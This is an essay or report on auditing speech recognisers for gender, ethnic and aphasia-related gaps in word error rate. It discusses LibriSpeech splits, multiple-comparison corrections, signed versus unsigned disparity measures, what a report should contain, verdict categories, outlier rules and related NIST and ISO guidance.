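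A plan gives less protection on a public benchmark, because anyone can run a recogniser on LibriSpeech in private and write the plan afterwards. Even without a private run, a vendor who commits to test-clean alone has a good idea which group will be served better, since nearly all published results show women served worse on test-clean and most show men served worse on test-other.

An audit plan for LibriSpeech should name both test splits and include a commitment to publish the two gaps between groups side by side. New recordings held by someone other than the vendor would be even better.

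### Correcting for many comparisons

If an audit runs twenty independent tests at the 5% level and there are no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Audits quickly reach that many tests, since the seven ethnic groups in Fair-Speech alone make 21 pairs.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The Holm correction is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with that same threshold, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer than the number of tests, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%.

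The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* recommends for comparisons of many subgroups, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an auditor reports. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives each p-value a limit based on its rank. The gap with the largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, as do all gaps with smaller p-values. Suppose five comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.013, 0.020, 0.041 and 0.30. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni or Holm. The first three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because 0.020 is below its limit of 3/5 × 0.05, or 0.03, while 0.041 is just above the next limit of 0.04.

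Holm's method seems right when an auditor plans to publicly accuse a vendor of serving a group badly, and Benjamini–Hochberg when the aim is to find groups that warrant a larger test. Either way, the auditor needs more speakers. With a Bonferroni correction for 21 comparisons, detecting a gap ratio of 1.2 would take about 183 speakers per group instead of 96.

An auditor who claims parity only when every comparison passes its own equivalence test doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because a false claim would require a group with a gap beyond the margin to pass by chance. No correction works if the auditor hides some of the tests, so the report has to state how many there were.

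### Measures that lose the direction

A report can include both splits and still conceal a reversal, because most common measures of disparity have no sign. The absolute gaps that ElGhazaly and colleagues published in November 2025 hide a change of sign on CognoSpeak's clinical interviews after two of their five forms of fine-tuning. These are the figures for the basic form, with the signed gap added:

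| | Women's WER | Men's WER | Published gap | Signed gap (men − women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20.08% | 21.14% | 1.06 | +1.06 |
| After fine-tuning | 43.59% | 42.23% | 1.36 | −1.36 |

The published gap grows by only 0.3 points, while the signed gap moves 2.4 points in the opposite direction. With 60 people in the test set, neither sign is reliable, but a reader of the last column would at least know to ask which group is served worse.

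ElGhazaly and colleagues saw that a small absolute gap can hide poor results for everybody, and proposed also reporting how much WER improves for the worst-served group. They treated men as that group throughout. On CognoSpeak, fine-tuning raised men's WER by roughly 100% and women's by 117%, so the added measure missed the larger increase.

Dividing the higher WER by the lower one also hides which group is served worse. Ginjala and colleagues prefer this max/min ratio because it does not depend on the scale of the error rates. For the recogniser Canary-Qwen-2.5B, it was 1.12 on Common Voice and 1.95 on Fair-Speech, which shows that the gap was larger on Fair-Speech but not that its direction reversed. Women had the higher WER on Common Voice and men on Fair-Speech, so dividing men's WER by women's gives 0.89 and 1.95. Ginjala and colleagues give each gender's WER in an appendix, so readers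 can work out the direction from there.

More elaborate formulas don't show which group is served worse. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* lists the largest gap between any two groups, the standard deviation across groups, the mean absolute deviation and the Gini coefficient. For two groups whose WERs differ by $d$ and average $\mu$, these equal $|d|$, $|d|/2$, $|d|/2$ and $|d|/(4\mu)$, none of which depends on the sign of $d$.

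Unsigned measures also exaggerate small gaps, because chance can only push them away from parity. If a recogniser had no gender gap, its max/min ratio on a split like test-other would still exceed 1.12 half the time. Averaging over splits makes this worse. Without their direction, the speaker-level LibriSpeech ratios of 0.88 and 1.28 become 1.14 and 1.28, which average about 1.21. The signed pooled estimate is 1.03.

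With more than two groups, a single number can't show the direction of every gap. An auditor can name a reference group and report every other group's signed gap from it. These gaps should be kept separate, because averaging them would let one group's disadvantage cancel another's advantage.

### What the report should contain

A report on splits that may disagree needs the following:

1. The number of speakers in each group and split. Readers who see "2,939 utterances" will trust test-other far more than readers who see "17 women and 16 men".
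2. Each group's WER and the signed gap, with a speaker-level interval. The WERs matter because a ratio can look good when everybody gets bad transcripts. Of the nine recognisers that Ginjala and colleagues tested on Fair-Speech, Wav2Vec2-large had the smallest ratio between the worst- and best-served ethnic groups, at 1.58, but its WER for Black speakers was 41.6%. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a ratio of 3.03 and a WER for Black speakers of 8.5%.
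3. A plot with one dot per speaker. It shows at a glance whether one group does worse generally or contains two or three people with very high error rates. LibriSpeech needs only 73 dots. For patients or very small groups, the auditor may have to leave off details that could identify someone.
4. The gap recalculated with each speaker left out in turn. Suppose 16 men have an average WER of 10%, and one of them has a WER of 25%. The other 15 average 9%, so leaving him out would reduce a gap ratio of 1.28 to 1.15. If removing one person changes the sign, the reader should know that.
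5. The text cleaning, the scoring program and the method of averaging. Without these details, readers can't tell why two papers gave Whisper-small opposite gaps on test-other. Publishing the recogniser's raw output would let others rescore it.
6. A test of whether the gap differs between splits. Without one, readers will tend to treat "significant here but not there" as a real difference.
7. A pooled estimate, together with the assumption that both splits share one gap. Somebody will average the splits anyway, probably without stating the assumption.
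8. The smallest detectable gap for each split, which tells readers whether the audit could have found the kind of gap they care about.
9. A verdict.

Most of this costs very little once an auditor has each speaker's WER. The list could fit on two pages.

### Three verdicts

The auditor should report one of three verdicts. *Gap shown* means that the 95% speaker-level interval excludes equality, and the auditor names the group served worse. *Gap ruled out beyond the margin* means that the recogniser has passed an equivalence test against a margin fixed beforehand. Any other result is *undetermined*.

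The first two verdicts can both apply. If the margin is 10%, a ratio of 1.05 with an interval from 1.02 to 1.08 shows that men are served worse, but by too little to matter by the audit's own standard. The second verdict is more useful in that case, with a sentence added to give the direction.

An audit should give a separate verdict for each split. If one split shows a gap and the other is undetermined, the auditor can report a gap only for the first kind of recording, and shouldn't suggest that the second has none. If the splits show gaps in opposite directions, the recogniser serves different groups worse on different kinds of speech, and a pooled verdict would hide that. If both are undetermined, pooling them may still produce a verdict for readers who accept the assumption behind pooling.

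Herron and colleagues argue that there is nothing wrong with reporting a statistically insignificant result, as long as the report labels it as such, because the lack of significance reflects the limits of current speech collections. This may reassure auditors who worry that "undetermined" looks like failure.

### A model paragraph for LibriSpeech

For the recogniser that Liu and colleagues tested, the summary might read as follows. The 10% margin is only an illustration, because they did not set one.

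> On test-clean (20 women and 20 men), the recogniser's WER was 12% lower for men than for women (gap ratio 0.88, speaker-level 95% interval 0.67 to 1.14). On test-other (17 women and 16 men), it was 28% higher for men (1.28, 0.93 to 1.76). Neither split shows which group the recogniser serves worse. The two ratios do not differ significantly (p = 0.08), but with so few speakers the test would miss many real differences. If the true gap is the same on both kinds of recording, the best estimate is 1.03 (0.84 to 1.26). A gap would need a ratio of about 1.46 on test-clean or 1.58 on test-other to have an 80% chance of being detected. Differences between the books women and men read may explain part of the disagreement. With a margin of 10%, the verdict is undetermined for each split and for both together. Ruling out a gap larger than 10% would take about 380 speakers of each gender, even if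 the recogniser's true WER is the same for both.

The same template gives a less clear-cut result for Qwen2-Audio, the newer model that Liu tested in 2026. With speaker terms in the regression, its gap ratio was 0.78 (0.60 to 1.01) on test-clean and 1.13 (0.88 to 1.45) on test-other. Neither gap is significant, but the two ratios differ by 2.0 standard errors (p ≈ 0.046), using the same calculation as for the 2021 recogniser. An auditor who reported only that neither split shows a gap would miss this difference.

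The evidence for a difference is still weak. Allowing for the small number of speakers raises the p-value to about 0.06, and adjusting for the text of each sentence alone raises it to about 0.18. The 73 speakers are also the same as in 2021, so this result isn't independent evidence that the gap depends on the kind of recording.

The test-clean interval still includes a WER two-thirds higher for women than for men. "Undetermined" therefore describes the result better than Liu's conclusion that speakers and texts, rather than gender, largely explain it.

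### Whether to drop extreme speakers

One unusual speaker can dominate a small group's error rate, so Herron and colleagues allow auditors to leave out speakers with extreme error rates. In their analysis of Fair-Speech, they removed speakers and utterances more than three standard deviations from the average. A WER above 100% may come from a wrong transcript or a broken file rather than the recogniser.

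But such a rule may exclude the people served worst, whom an audit exists to find. Mei and colleagues found an average WER of 11.7% for the 98 people with anomic aphasia, a mild form, and 30.5% for the 12 with global aphasia, the most severe. Dropping the highest error rates among all the speakers with aphasia would mostly exclude people with severe aphasia, which would make the recognisers look more accurate.

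The rule also tends to shrink gaps between groups. Suppose the typical WER is 10% in one large group and 20% in another of equal size, with a speaker spread of 0.45 in both. Removing everyone more than three standard deviations above the combined average would exclude about 3% of the worse-served group and almost nobody from the other. The ratio of their average WERs would fall from 2.0 to about 1.9. This change is small, but every excluded speaker has a WER above 46%.

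The rule has no effect in groups of ten or fewer if the auditor calculates the limit within each group. A member of a group of $n$ can lie at most $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the group's average, which is 2.85 for ten people, so nobody can exceed the limit. These small groups are also where one speaker distorts the average most.

Filtering recordings by sound quality raises a similar problem. Herron and colleagues removed recordings in which the speech was less than 10 decibels louder than the noise. They note that some groups, such as Fair-Speech's low-income speakers, are more likely to record in poor conditions. If poor people's homes are noisier, a dictation product has to work despite that noise.

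A better rule is to exclude a recording only if a listener who doesn't know the speaker's group or WER confirms a defect, such as a transcript that belongs to another file. All other recordings stay in the main result. The auditor can add a second result without the extreme speakers, and say how many speakers from each group it leaves out. If the two results disagree about which group is served worse, the auditor should base the verdict on the main result.

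### How this compares with current guidance

The closest guidance for speech is the framework by Mei and colleagues. They ask auditors to score transcripts under several cleaning methods, break broad groups into smaller ones and use several metrics, including the rate of invented phrases, which WER doesn't measure separately. They also corrected for multiple tests and, in their regressions, accounted for dependence between recordings by the same person.

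Following this advice would have exposed many of the problems described here, but it also gives a vendor more results to choose from. Five cleaning methods, five types of aphasia and ten metrics produce 250 figures per recogniser. The framework therefore works best if the auditor names one main result in advance and publishes the others as checks.

Asking the people concerned, as Mei and colleagues suggest, is a good way to choose the cleaning method. All six people with aphasia who answered the question preferred the most heavily cleaned transcripts, because those came closest to what they had meant to say. Their preference is a better basis for a scoring rule than a programmer's default setting, although six people can't speak for everyone with aphasia.

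The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a more general report in February 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which recommends fitting explicit statistical models to benchmark results, including mixed models like those Liu and colleagues use. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the report responds to evaluations that rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty.

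According to Future Ethics, a research lab, the report's core advice is to choose an explicit model, disclose its assumptions and in some cases report several models. An audit would follow that advice by reporting the separate and pooled LibriSpeech gaps together and stating the assumption behind the pooled one. The report is about large language models, so a speech auditor has to substitute speakers for test questions. NIST has also drafted practices for running automated benchmarks, but its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

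The most formal guidance comes from biometrics, the technology of recognising people by their faces, fingerprints or voices. The ISO/IEC standard *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024) covers uncertainty, sample size, the description of the test population and results from previously collected datasets, all of which matter for LibriSpeech. It allows gaps between groups to be reported as differences or ratios. For example, error rates of 10% and 20% differ by 10 percentage points, or by a factor of 2.

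For more than two groups, the standard offers two measures, the Gini coefficient and the ratio of the largest error rate to the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. Neither shows which group is served worst. With two groups, the second measure would equal the square root of the max/min ratio.

The standard doesn't cover transcription or explain how to find the cause of a difference, so an auditor would need other methods to find out whether LibriSpeech's reversal came from voices, books or chance. *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a revision as under way, with a start date of January 2025.

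### Can the public use such a report?

A simple answer, such as a single fairness score, is useful only if it is stable. Mei and colleagues found that Whisper ranked third of six recognisers for people with anomic aphasia and last for people with global aphasia, so one overall ranking would mislead one group or the other. Still, few people choosing a dictation app will read about speaker-level intervals, and a vendor with a simple claim may well be more persuasive than an auditor who reports nine items.

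The technical report and the public summary can be separate documents. Journalists, regulators and rival researchers need the first one to check the second. For Qwen2-Audio, the public summary could be four sentences:

> In one test, the system made 32 mistakes per 1,000 words for men and 45 for women. In another, it made 69 for men and 59 for women. Each test included only 30 to 40 people, so we cannot tell from these results which group the system serves worse in general, or conclude that it treats women and men equally.

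The last sentence is there because readers may take "we can't tell" to mean "no problem", and a vendor has a strong incentive to encourage that reading. Before publishing, an auditor could show the summary to a few people who don't work with statistics and ask which group the system serves worse. If they name a group or answer "neither", the summary needs rewriting.
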